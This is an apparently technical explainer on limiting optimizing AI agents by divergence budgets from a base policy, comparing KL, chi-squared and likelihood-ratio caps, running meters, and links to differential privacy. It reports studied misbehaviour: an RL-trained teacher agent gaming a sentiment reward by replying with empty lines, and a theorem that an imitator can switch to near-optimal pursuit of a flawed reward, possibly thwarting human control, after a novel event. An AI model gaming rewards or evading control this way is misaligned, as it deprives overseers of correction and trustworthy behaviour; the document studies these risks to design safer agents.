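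These totals can differ widely, as the six safety checks show. The base policy skips each check with probability 0.1, and an agent that quantilizes each check with q = 0.5 skips it with probability 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9), or 0.044 nats, per step and 0.27 nats for the episode. The maximum log-ratio is ln 2 per step and 4.2 nats for the episode. The episode maximum occurs only when the agent skips all six checks and causes the harm. That trajectory is 64 times as likely under the agent as under the base policy, but it adds almost nothing to the KL divergence because the agent follows it, on average, only once in 15,625 episodes.

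Averaging also lets an agent depart much further from the base policy in rare episodes. If an emergency arises in one episode in a hundred, an average limit of 2.3 nats per episode allows up to 230 nats in the emergency, which hardly constrains the agent. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) prevents this with a lifetime KL constraint, which covers everything the agent will ever do and takes the largest value over all the observations it might receive.

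### What each budget guarantees

Suppose the maximum log-ratio is at most B, so that no trajectory is more than e^B times as likely under the agent as under the base policy. The single-choice proof then carries over, with e^B in place of 1/q:

E_π[C] = E_b[L·C] ≤ e^B κ.

This holds for every hidden cost, including one that requires a particular sequence of steps, and the designer needs to know only κ. The same argument caps the probability of any single event at e^B times its base probability. A lemma in the information-theory paper *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) confirms this cap.

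Chi-squared divergence is the average of L − 1 under the agent, which equals the average of (L − 1)² under the base policy. Because L averages 1 under the base policy, the rise in expected cost is a covariance:

E_π[C] − κ = E_b[(L − 1)(C − κ)].

A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

E_π[C] ≤ κ + σ√χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the hidden cost over the base policy's episodes. The designer now needs σ as well as κ, and σ is the harder of the two to estimate, because rare and severe harms dominate it.

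For KL, the bound runs through an exponential of the cost. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

E_b[e^(λC)] ≥ E_π[e^(λC)/L] ≥ e^(λE_π[C] − KL),

and taking logarithms gives

E_π[C] ≤ ( KL + ln E_b[e^(λC)] ) / λ.

This bound is useful only if e^(λC) has a finite average under the base policy for some λ. The average is always finite if the cost has a maximum. If the cost's tail thins out as fast as a normal distribution's, the best choice of λ gives a bound of about κ + σ√(2·KL). But some costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a cost above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. The average is then infinite for every λ, and so is the bound.

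A designer can also choose a measure between chi-squared and the maximum log-ratio from the family of Rényi divergences. To use a limit of order α, the designer must know the base policy's average of C^(α/(α−1)), where C is the cost. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), a paper on training neural networks, restates and proves the lemma behind this result. At order 2, which corresponds to chi-squared, the required average is that of the squared cost. At order 11 it is the average of C^1.1, and at infinite order it is κ itself.

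### A disaster with a base probability of one in a million

A 0.1-quantilizer is the base policy conditional on landing in the best tenth of its options. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that when a policy is conditioned on an event in this way, its Rényi divergence from the original policy is the same at every order and equals the negative logarithm of the event's probability. The quantilizer's KL divergence and maximum log-ratio are therefore both ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The order-2 Rényi divergence, ln(1 + χ²), is also ln 10, so the chi-squared divergence is 9.

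Suppose a designer knows one of these three numbers and nothing else about the agent, and fears a disaster that the base policy causes once in a million episodes. The maximum log-ratio caps the agent's risk at 10 times that, or 0.00001. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) derive caps for the other two measures in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, using the fact that processing two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. If the base probability is p, the chi-squared cap is p + √(p(1 − p)χ²), or 0.003. The KL cap is (KL + ln(1 + p(e^c − 1)))/c for any positive c. Setting c = ln(1/p) = 13.8 gives 0.22, and the best c gives 0.2.

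| What the designer knows | Cap if the base probability is one in a million | Cap if it is one in a trillion | Cap on the stock trader's expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum log-ratio 2.3 | 0.00001 | 0.00000000001 | 10 |
| Chi-squared 9 | 0.003 | 0.000003 | 31 |
| KL 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 64 |

The KL cap depends only weakly on how rare the disaster is. Making the disaster a million times rarer under the base policy only halves the cap. The last column shows the earlier example of the trader who sets off a crash, at a hidden cost of 100, in 1% of cases. The measures differ much less there because the harm is already fairly common.

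A better proof wouldn't lower the caps for the disaster, because an agent that acts as the base policy does in 80% of episodes and deliberately causes the disaster in the other 20% has a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats. The quantilizer's probability of causing the disaster never exceeds 0.00001, but a designer who knows only the KL divergence can't tell the two agents apart.

The same loss of information affects best-of-n selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n on its KL divergence, which is 1.4 nats for best-of-10. From this figure alone, the designer could conclude only that the disaster's probability is below 0.13, whereas the maximum log-ratio, ln 10, shows that it is below 0.00001.

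### What each measure costs in utility and training

A looser guarantee does allow somewhat better performance. Under a limit on the maximum log-ratio, the best agent is the quantilizer. Under a KL limit, the best agent multiplies each option's base probability by e^(U/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves. A smaller β makes the agent favor high scores more strongly and uses more of the KL budget. Under a chi-squared limit, the multiplier rises linearly with the score and is zero below some threshold.

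| Limit | Gain when scores are normally distributed, in standard deviations | Trader's expected profit | Trader's chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum log-ratio 2.3 | 1.75 | 8.6 | 10% |
| Chi-squared 9 | 1.87 | 16.8 | 30% |
| KL 2.3 | 2.15 | 32.6 | 64% |

When scores are normally distributed, limiting KL divergence raises the average score about a fifth more than setting the same limit on the maximum log-ratio. The trader's profit rises by much more, but only because the exponential multiplier shifts probability to the crash, the best-scoring option. The crash then happens about as often as a KL limit of 2.3 allows.

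Comparing the measures at equal budgets makes KL look better than it should, because their guarantees differ so much. To hold the risk of the one-in-a-million disaster to 0.00001 with a KL limit, a designer would have to set the limit at 0.000014 nats. That limit allows a gain of at most 0.005 standard deviations on normally distributed scores. A chi-squared limit with the same guarantee allows a gain of 0.009, while the quantilizer gains 1.75 with that guarantee.

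KL is popular mainly because it is easy to train with. A training program can estimate it step by step by averaging log-ratios over the agent's own episodes. Chi-squared requires averaging the likelihood ratio itself, and a few rare episodes can account for nearly all of that average. For example, an agent that uses its entire chi-squared limit of 9 to make the one-in-a-million disaster more likely causes it in three episodes out of a thousand, and those three account for the whole divergence. In a sample of 200 episodes, the designer would more often than not see none of them and estimate a divergence near zero. No amount of sampling can establish the maximum ratio, so the designer has to build that limit into the agent, for instance by keeping a running total of its log-ratios and allowing no choice that could take the total past B.

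Chi-squared may be worth the extra effort. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested both penalties on agents with flawed rewards, with five training runs per setting. Chi-squared often gave higher true reward than KL, which the paper attributes to its stronger penalty on behavior outside the base policy's usual range. The larger improvement in those tests came from penalizing differences from the base policy in which states the agent visits.

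A KL penalty limits an episode's distance from the base policy only if training measures the distance from that policy. Some common methods instead penalize the change from the policy just before each update, as the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* describes. Many small updates, each within its limit, can then move the agent arbitrarily far from the base policy.

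### Heavy-tailed errors and "catastrophic Goodhart"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to earn a high score from a reward model fitted to people's judgments, usually with a penalty on KL divergence from the original language model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty protects the designer when the reward model is wrong. They write the proxy utility as U = V + X, where V is what the designer wants and X is the reward model's error. They prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from X while V is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better on V than the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good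 measure once it becomes a target.

The proof constructs the policy by picking a very high score t and raising the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score, since the agent gains at least t with probability c/t. The KL divergence from the base policy is about c/t times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

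Suppose, for example, that under the base policy the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so errors above 10,000 occur once in a trillion episodes. An agent that produces such errors once in a thousand episodes raises the average error by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. An agent that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 episodes also raises the average by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The chi-squared divergences of these two policies are a million and a hundred million, so any moderate chi-squared limit excludes them. A limit of 9 would keep the rise in average error to at most 2.6. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, as with 1/x², a chi-squared limit no longer bounds the rise, but a limit on the maximum log-ratio still does.

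Heavy tails also hurt quantilizers, but differently. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average V back to the base policy's, because the options that pass have large errors rather than high V. Such a quantilizer is useless, but its expected hidden cost stays below κ/q, whereas a KL budget does not bound a heavy-tailed cost.

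With light-tailed errors, a small KL budget can raise the average error only slightly. If the errors are also independent of V and V has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes V as large as the designer likes. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applied. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked normal or otherwise light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy.

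These results suggest that the two reward models have light-tailed errors, but they don't prove it. Scores can be light-tailed even when the errors are heavy-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues think this is unusual. The search also covered only part of the possible token sequences, so they can't rule out catastrophic Goodhart in some situations. Light tails are also not enough by themselves. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that true quality falls when training pushes a reward model's score too far, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality. In one of their examples, the error is normally distributed when quality is near average and zero otherwise, so every extremely high score comes from a mediocre answer. They also note that clipping the reward, which removes heavy tails, can misstate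 the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

Wahi's later analysis distinguishes an agent's distance from the base policy from its exposure to errors in the proxy. If the proxy's error is constant, the agent can move any distance from the base policy without harm, because the proxy still ranks the options correctly. If the base policy already triggers a scoring flaw occasionally, the agent may be able to exploit that flaw heavily with only a small divergence. A divergence budget therefore helps most when the proxy is accurate close to the base policy.

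### When the base policy is only an imitation

The bounds above are relative to the policy from which the agent's budget is measured. In practice, that policy is a model trained to imitate trusted people, and the imitation is never exact. Suppose a person never disables a certain alarm, but a model trained on that person's record disables it with probability 0.01. The imitation is close, since the person's KL divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly uses none of its budget, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes disables the alarm.

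Cohen and his coauthors, including Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell, show that the gap remains even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator is Bayesian and considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators choose their actions. It gives a hypothesis whose program is n bits long a starting weight of 2^(−n), then updates the weights on the demonstrators' record. Their Theorem 1 concerns what happens when an event E that is simple to describe occurs for the first time.

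1. For each hypothesis in the mixture, there is another that agrees with it until E happens and afterwards pursues near-maximal proxy utility.
2. The record supports both equally, because E has never happened.
3. The switching version needs a slightly longer program, which also has to describe E, the proxy utility and a target level of success. Call the extra length Δ bits.
4. The imitator must therefore leave at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability on the switching versions, even if the demonstrators would never behave that way.
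5. An agent that simply adopts the switching policy uses at most Δ bits of KL, or 0.69Δ nats, for the rest of its life.

If Δ were 30 bits, 21 nats would be enough for the agent to get near-optimal proxy utility indefinitely. The agent would use them when it switches, and the total wouldn't grow with the horizon. Cohen and colleagues expect that near-optimal pursuit of a flawed reward could include thwarting human control, so they regard a constraint that permits such pursuit as a failure.

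A budget on the maximum log-ratio also fails here. The switching policy makes every sequence of actions at most 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, so it fits within the same budget. The bound e^B κ still holds, but κ is now the imitator's expected cost, including the harm it would do in the 2^(−Δ) of cases where it switches. That harm can't be estimated from the demonstrators' spotless record.

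More data barely helps, because the theorem's bound does not depend on the size of the record. A longer record only makes it more likely that simple events have already happened, so the simplest event that has yet to happen takes more bits to describe. The number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. Developers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, since new road conditions keep turning up despite enormous datasets.

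Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability. An agent with a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy, even if its base policy matches the trusted person exactly. A finite KL limit at least prevents the agent from causing outcomes that are impossible under the base policy.

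### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether a real model behaves like this, the same team trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model close to the state of the art in 2024. Mixtral was also the base policy. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

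The usual method, a fixed KL penalty per token, was hard to tune. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible, and any penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore designed a network that could not exceed a KL limit given to it as an input, and raised the limit gradually to a final budget for the whole episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

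The agents learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tended to get an empty line from the student in reply, which the rating model scored as neutral, or 0.5. Agents with 20 nats used them to switch to this pattern in their first few turns, then repeated it using almost no more. They also changed from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the 256 tokens. Agents with 10 nats used nearly all of them on the same strategy but carried it out less reliably.

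GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts in pairs and judged the plain base model the better teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 84.7% with the 10-nat agents. A likelihood ratio of e^10 is about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They conclude that the agents, though within 10 nats of the model, were probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data.

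When the chat was lengthened without changing the total KL budget, empty replies were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token had fallen. A designer who reports only the average KL per token would have missed this. The experiment supports the part of the theorem about redirecting an imitator toward simple behavior with little KL divergence. It doesn't show that near-optimal behavior is simple in general, and empty replies in a chat are far less serious than a catastrophe.

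### Agents that ask for help

The same researchers propose a more cautious base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis about the demonstrators. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the base policy gives it 0. The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as one of the plausible hypotheses is true, this policy never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. Any agent within a KL budget of the cautious policy is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrators.

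An earlier theorem for this kind of imitator limits its requests by showing that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. This still allows many requests. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies the condition and gives about 2,000 expected requests in the first million steps. The exact method is also impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues mention an ensemble of models as a possible approximation, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might miss a hypothesis that matters.

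Two commenters on the LessWrong post of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* questioned what such an agent could achieve. One wrote that the plan works until the designer wants something the demonstrators couldn't do. Another argued that people can judge an outcome, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never take the steps toward it. The paper partly concedes the point and claims only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance." A third commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through tiny changes, and suggested measuring KL on summaries of a conversation as well as on its tokens.

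Later work keeps the mentor but moves away from the KL budget. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. It can ask a mentor what to do, and it assumes that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. They want the agent's record to approach the mentor's over time.

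In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that maximizes reward almost all the time but expects that unfamiliar situations could bring a very large loss. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, while the agent's beliefs allow for a reward of −L. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from novelty and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor when its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that a mentor must bring about any sufficiently simple kind of event before the optimizing part of the agent can. The second result addresses the weakness that Theorem 1 exposes, the first occurrence of something simple. Like the cautious imitator, the agent relies on an ideal form of reasoning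 that no computer can carry out exactly.

### Counting the budget in bits of choice

A budget of B nats is B/0.69 bits, so a 0.1-quantilizer has 3.3 bits and a 10-nat agent has 14.4. In November 2021, the LessWrong user itaibn0 turned this into an objection in the post *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*. They claimed that a quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits.

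Suppose the base distribution consists of random strategies, and a strategy that takes n bits to describe makes up about 2^(−n) of them. The best n-bit strategy then either occupies roughly the top 2^(−n) of the distribution or ranks below it, so a quantilizer that samples from that top fraction does at least as well. Conversely, a program can list random strategies in a fixed order, and one from the top 2^(−n) will probably appear within the first few times 2^n entries. Specifying its position takes about n bits, so an optimizer with that much output can match the quantilizer. Researchers had already considered restricting a powerful AI's output to make it safe and were not satisfied with the idea, and itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers fail for the same reason.

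Replies to the post focused on the assumption that the base distribution is random. Almost all random motor commands leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over them needs an extremely small q to do anything useful, and with that q it could do almost anything. Suppose instead that people steer the robot by joystick and make coffee about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer that imitates them is equivalent to an optimizer with two bits of output, but those bits only choose which of four human attempts the robot carries out, so they can't specify a plan that no person would try.

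The equivalence is therefore compatible with the cost bound. Choosing the best of 2^n samples from the base policy uses n bits, and its expected cost is at most 2^n κ, the same bound as for the quantilizer. Whether this is safe depends on κ. Counting in bits also makes it easy to see how selection compounds over steps. An agent that quantilizes with q = 0.9 at each of 100 steps uses about 0.15 bits per step and about 15 bits in total.

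Cohen and colleagues' theorem shows that the reply about human imitation stops working after an unprecedented event. A Bayesian imitator then gives a simple strategy of Δ extra bits a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), which is nearly what itaibn0 assumed about random strategies. In familiar situations, 15 bits select among things people do, but in a new one they may be enough to specify a plan of the optimizer's own.

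## Weakening selection at each step as the episode gets longer

The simplest way to divide a budget for the whole episode among its steps is in equal shares. For a total factor of 1/q over T steps, the agent quantilizes at each step with the fraction q^(1/T). The T likelihood ratios then multiply to exactly 1/q, so the expected hidden harm of the episode is at most κ/q, whatever form the harm takes. The agent needs no simulator and can keep selecting as events unfold.

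The drawback is that the step fraction quickly approaches 1. For an overall q of 0.1, it is 0.68 at 6 steps, 0.977 at 100 and 0.998 at 1,000. Training methods that cap the ratio at each step have the same problem. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds a product of k later ratios by (1 + ε)^k when no single ratio exceeds 1 + ε. An overall q of 0.1 allows a total ratio of 10, and solving (1 + ε)^100 = 10 gives ε = 0.023. Over 100 steps, then, no action may become more than 2.3% more likely than under the base policy.

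In the example of the six safety checks, an agent with a step fraction of 0.68 skips each check with probability 0.1/0.68, or 0.147. It skips all six with probability 0.147^6, or one in 100,000, which is the κ/q that the designer wanted. The agent skips 0.88 checks on average, compared with 0.6 for the base policy and 2.2 for an agent that selects among whole plans under the same ceiling.

### What equal shares cost

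In the earlier example, an episode has 100 independent rounds whose scores under the base policy are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Discarding the worst 2.3% of options in each round raises its average score by 0.055, so the episode gains about 5.5, compared with 17.5 for whole-plan selection. The agent avoids blunders and otherwise acts much as the base policy does.

Lengthening the episode adds very little to the total gain from selection. Let B = ln(1/q), which is 2.3 when q is 0.1. Each of the T steps can discard a share of about B/T, and discarding the lowest small share p of a normal distribution raises its mean by about p√(2 ln(1/p)) standard deviations. The total gain over T steps is therefore roughly B√(2 ln(T/B)), which grows like the square root of log T.

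An agent can instead reweight actions by e^(μ × score), the best form of reweighting under a KL limit, and keep μ small. If scores are normal with variance 1, this raises the average score in each round by μ and uses μ²/2 nats of KL. If the agent spreads B nats equally over T rounds, μ is √(2B/T) and the total gain is √(2BT), which for a fixed B grows in proportion to √T.

| Rounds | Step fraction for q = 0.1 | Gain from equal shares | Gain from reweighting with 2.3 nats of KL |
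|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 5.5 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 7.2 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 0.9998 | 8.6 | 215 |

Reweighting does not cap the likelihood ratio, because e^(μ × score) has no maximum. Suppose a harm occurs exactly when the total score over 100 rounds passes a threshold that the base policy passes once in a million episodes. The reweighted agent passes it about once in 220 episodes, roughly 4,600 times as often. With equal shares, the harm can be at most 10 times as likely as under the base policy.

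### Spending more where choices matter

The proof doesn't require the step fractions to be equal. The bound κ/q holds whenever their product is at least q, so the agent can select strongly at some steps and follow the base policy at others.

Uneven shares help because a few steps usually matter more than the rest. A software agent's choice of database affects the result far more than its choice of variable names. If ten of the 100 rounds have a standard deviation of 10, while the other ninety still have 1, equal shares gain 10.5. Using the whole budget on the ten important rounds, with a fraction of 0.794 at each, gains 36 under the same ceiling.

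Designers can fix uneven shares of the selection budget in advance if they know which steps will be important. Usually they don't, but the agent can find out as it goes by sampling options from the base policy and scoring them. Selecting among options with nearly equal scores gains little, so the agent can save its budget for steps where the scores differ widely. How much it uses at each step then depends on what has happened so far.

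### A running meter

An agent can spend its budget this way and keep the guarantee if it keeps a meter:

1. Before the episode, set the meter to B = ln(1/q).
2. At each step, choose a log-ratio cap ε_t in light of everything that has happened so far. The cap may not exceed what remains on the meter, or a fixed maximum for any single step.
3. Quantilize with the fraction e^(−ε_t), so that no action becomes more than e^(ε_t) times as likely as under the base policy.
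4. Subtract ε_t from the meter.
5. When the meter reaches zero, follow the base policy until the episode ends.

To prove the bound, pick any complete trajectory. Each cap along it is a definite number, because it depends only on what came before that step. The likelihood ratio L of the trajectory is a product of step ratios, so

L ≤ e^(ε_1) × e^(ε_2) × … × e^(ε_T) = e^(ε_1 + … + ε_T) ≤ e^B = 1/q.

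The caps may differ on another trajectory, but their sum is still at most B, so L is at most 1/q and the expected hidden cost is at most κ/q. The proof requires the agent to fix each cap before it draws its action. If the agent made an action ten times as likely and then recorded a cap of zero, the first inequality would fail.

*InterQ-RL* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives the same product for a trajectory cut off at any point, so the bound also holds partway through an episode.

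The meter fixes a flaw in the method that treats selection as inference. In the earlier example, that method raised a trader's chance of making a rash bet on a bad morning from 1% to 100%. A metered agent with the same q of 0.505 could raise it to at most 1.98%.

This meter adds the log-ratio of whichever action the agent favored most relative to the base policy, even if the agent takes a different one. A less strict version adds the log-ratio of the action the agent takes, which is negative if the agent had made that action less likely. For example, the agent that aimed to skip at least two of the six checks skipped the first with probability 36%, against the base policy's 10%. Skipping that check adds ln 3.6, or 1.28 nats, to the total. Carrying it out subtracts 0.34 nats, because the agent had lowered the probability of doing so from 90% to 64%. The bound still holds as long as the agent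 allows no action that could take its total past B, because L is then at most 1/q on every trajectory.

With refunds, an agent in the 100 normal rounds can do as well as whole-plan selection if it can calculate at every step its chance of reaching a target total. A quantilizer with a hard cutoff gets no refunds. Every option it keeps has the same ratio (apart from the one that straddles the cutoff), so it uses the full cap whichever option it draws, which is why equal shares do so poorly.

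### A meter for language models

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a running budget to stop language models from copying protected books. Its "risky" model learned from mixed data, so it writes well but sometimes reproduces long passages. A "safe" model, trained only on openly licensed text, serves as the base policy. For each token, the method takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' predictions. This blend stays as close to the risky model as it can while keeping its KL divergence from the safe model within the current allowance. For a total budget K and a maximum length T, the allowance grows by K/T at each token, and any unused part carries over. If the allowance falls to zero, the next token comes from the safe model alone.

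The main test paired Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. Among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, the best scored 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.0 out of 5 for fluency. The safe model alone scored 0.09 and 3.0. The blended system ran about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone.

Carrying unused budget over gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than either a fixed allowance per token or a lump sum, where the risky model writes freely until the budget runs out. Copying tended to begin early in a passage, so a lump sum leaves the risky model unrestrained when it is most likely to copy. The method also deducts a "prefix debt" from the budget before writing starts if the prompt looks like something the risky model has memorized. A version that limits the maximum log-ratio instead of KL did better on fluency and worse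 on accuracy.

The formal guarantee probably explains little of this success. The texts ran to 200 tokens and the smallest allowance was 0.1 per token, so K was never below 20. A KL budget of that size was enough for the silent teachers described earlier. The protection more likely comes from how the method allocates its budget and from the safe model not having been trained on the books.

### The same problem in differential privacy

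Researchers in differential privacy have worked on compounding since 2006. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person's record is in the data. An algorithm meets the standard with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of outputs G,

P(output in G, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(output in G, second dataset) + δ.

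If the agent replaces the first dataset and the base policy replaces the second, this condition with δ = 0 limits the maximum log-ratio to ε. Each database query leaks a little more information, just as each selective step moves an agent further from its base policy.

Under the basic composition theorem, the ε values of successive questions add up. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) extends this to analysts who choose each ε after seeing earlier answers. It defines a privacy filter, which cuts off access before the total loss passes a preset limit, and a privacy odometer, which gives a running upper bound on the loss without a preset limit. It also proves that adding up the chosen values makes a valid filter, by the same argument that proves the running meter.

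Advanced composition is a theorem under which the loss adds up more slowly, in exchange for a positive δ. It relies on the log-ratios at different steps being sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so that over many steps they partly cancel. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, proved that analysts can have this better rate even when they choose their caps along the way. An analyst has to stop before

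√(2 ln(1/δ) × V) + V/2

exceeds the target ε, where V is the sum of the squared caps, including the next one. With a target of 2.3 and a δ of one in a million, V can reach 0.177. Over 100 steps this allows a cap of 0.042 per step, compared with 0.023 under equal shares. Over 10,000 steps it allows 0.0042, compared with 0.00023.

A quantilizer can't use this allowance. The theorem requires each step's ratio to be between e^(−ε_t) and e^(ε_t), but a hard cutoff gives discarded options a ratio of zero. The ratios also don't cancel across steps, because every option a quantilizer keeps has a ratio above 1. If an agent keeps the best 96% of its options at each of 100 steps, every trajectory it produces has a ratio of about 59.

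To benefit, the agent has to soften its rule, for instance by multiplying the probabilities of roughly the better half of its options by e^(ε_t) and those of the rest by e^(−ε_t). On the normal rounds, this gains 3.4 over 100 rounds, compared with 5.5 from equal shares. But its gain grows like the square root of T and overtakes equal shares at a little under 400 rounds. It reaches 10.6 over 1,000 rounds and 34 over 10,000, while equal shares gain 7.2 and 8.6.

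### What the small failure probability allows

If δ is one in a million, the agent's chance of causing any given disaster is at most 10 times the base policy's chance plus one in a million. If no harm can exceed some maximum M, the expected hidden cost is at most κ/q + δM. A designer who can estimate M reasonably well may accept this bound in exchange for a longer episode.

If harm is unbounded, so is the extra term. Suppose the base policy causes a harm of one billion once in 10^15 episodes, so κ is one millionth. A δ of one millionth would let an agent cause that harm once in a million episodes, making the expected harm 1,000, or a billion times κ. Whitehouse and colleagues describe δ as room for rare "catastrophic" failures in which the privacy loss is infinite. A database owner may accept that risk, but a quantilizer is meant to limit such events.

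Even in the worst case, the softened rule's trajectory ratio cannot exceed the product of its caps. That product is 67 over 100 rounds, which is tolerable, but about 600,000 over 1,000 rounds. An agent using the softened rule can keep the full bound κ/q if it also tracks the running sum of its realized log-ratios and returns to the base policy in the rare episodes where that sum reaches its limit.

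Rogers and colleagues also warn that the advanced composition formula requires a schedule fixed beforehand. An analyst who works for as long as seems useful can put the caps actually used into the basic composition formula, but not into the advanced one. Someone who decides when to stop by looking at the results can stop just when chance has pushed the loss unusually high. Whitehouse's filter avoids this problem because the analyst fixes the total in advance.

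### When the meter reaches zero

A database owner whose privacy budget runs out can prevent further leaks by refusing to answer more questions, but an agent halfway through a task has no equally harmless option.

Acting as the base policy would keep the proof intact because every later ratio is 1, but it can still go badly in practice. The agent may leave the base policy in a situation it rarely encounters, such as a half-finished plan more ambitious than any a person would have started. In principle κ includes the harm that follows, but an estimate of κ from ordinary demonstrations would rest on few such cases. The base policy also might not undo what the agent began. An imitator tends to continue the pattern in its context, so one that inherits a chat full of empty lines may keep writing them.

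Stopping is also an action with its own likelihood ratio, even though it sounds more cautious. Suppose the base policy abandons a database migration halfway once in 10,000 episodes. An agent that stops whenever its meter runs out might do so in half of its episodes, 5,000 times as often, and the bound κ/q no longer applies. Stopping suits tasks where an unfinished job does no harm, such as drafting a document. But the designer has to judge which tasks those are, and the quantilizer was meant to make such specific judgments about harm unnecessary.

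Asking a person brings in judgment that neither policy has, but it takes that person's time. If the person then acts as the base policy would, the κ/q ceiling still holds. If the person refills the meter so that the agent can continue, the factors multiply, so a second grant of 2.3 nats raises the ceiling from 10κ to 100κ. The way the designer scores interruptions also affects how often the agent asks. Cohen and colleagues note that giving unfinished episodes a utility of zero would encourage their agent to choose its own action whenever its constraint allows. That saves people's time but teaches the agent to avoid asking.

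For work with lasting effects, a reasonable default is to return to the base policy and notify a person. The bound holds while nobody responds, and the person can step in if the situation looks unfamiliar.

### Episodes of unknown length

Equal shares require the designer to know T. If the designer sets the fraction at 0.977 for 100 steps and the episode runs to 300, the ceiling rises from 10κ to 1,000κ. A meter prevents this because the agent stops selecting once it has used the budget. A wrong estimate of T can then only reduce capability, since the agent either uses up the budget too early or finishes with some unused.

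Agents are poor at making this estimate themselves. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, partway through tasks and asked how much more budget they would need to finish. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repair and warehouse management, with budgets of tokens, turns, money, time and storage space. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. An agent that divided its remaining divergence budget by such estimates would use too much of it early and have to follow the base policy for the last part of the task.

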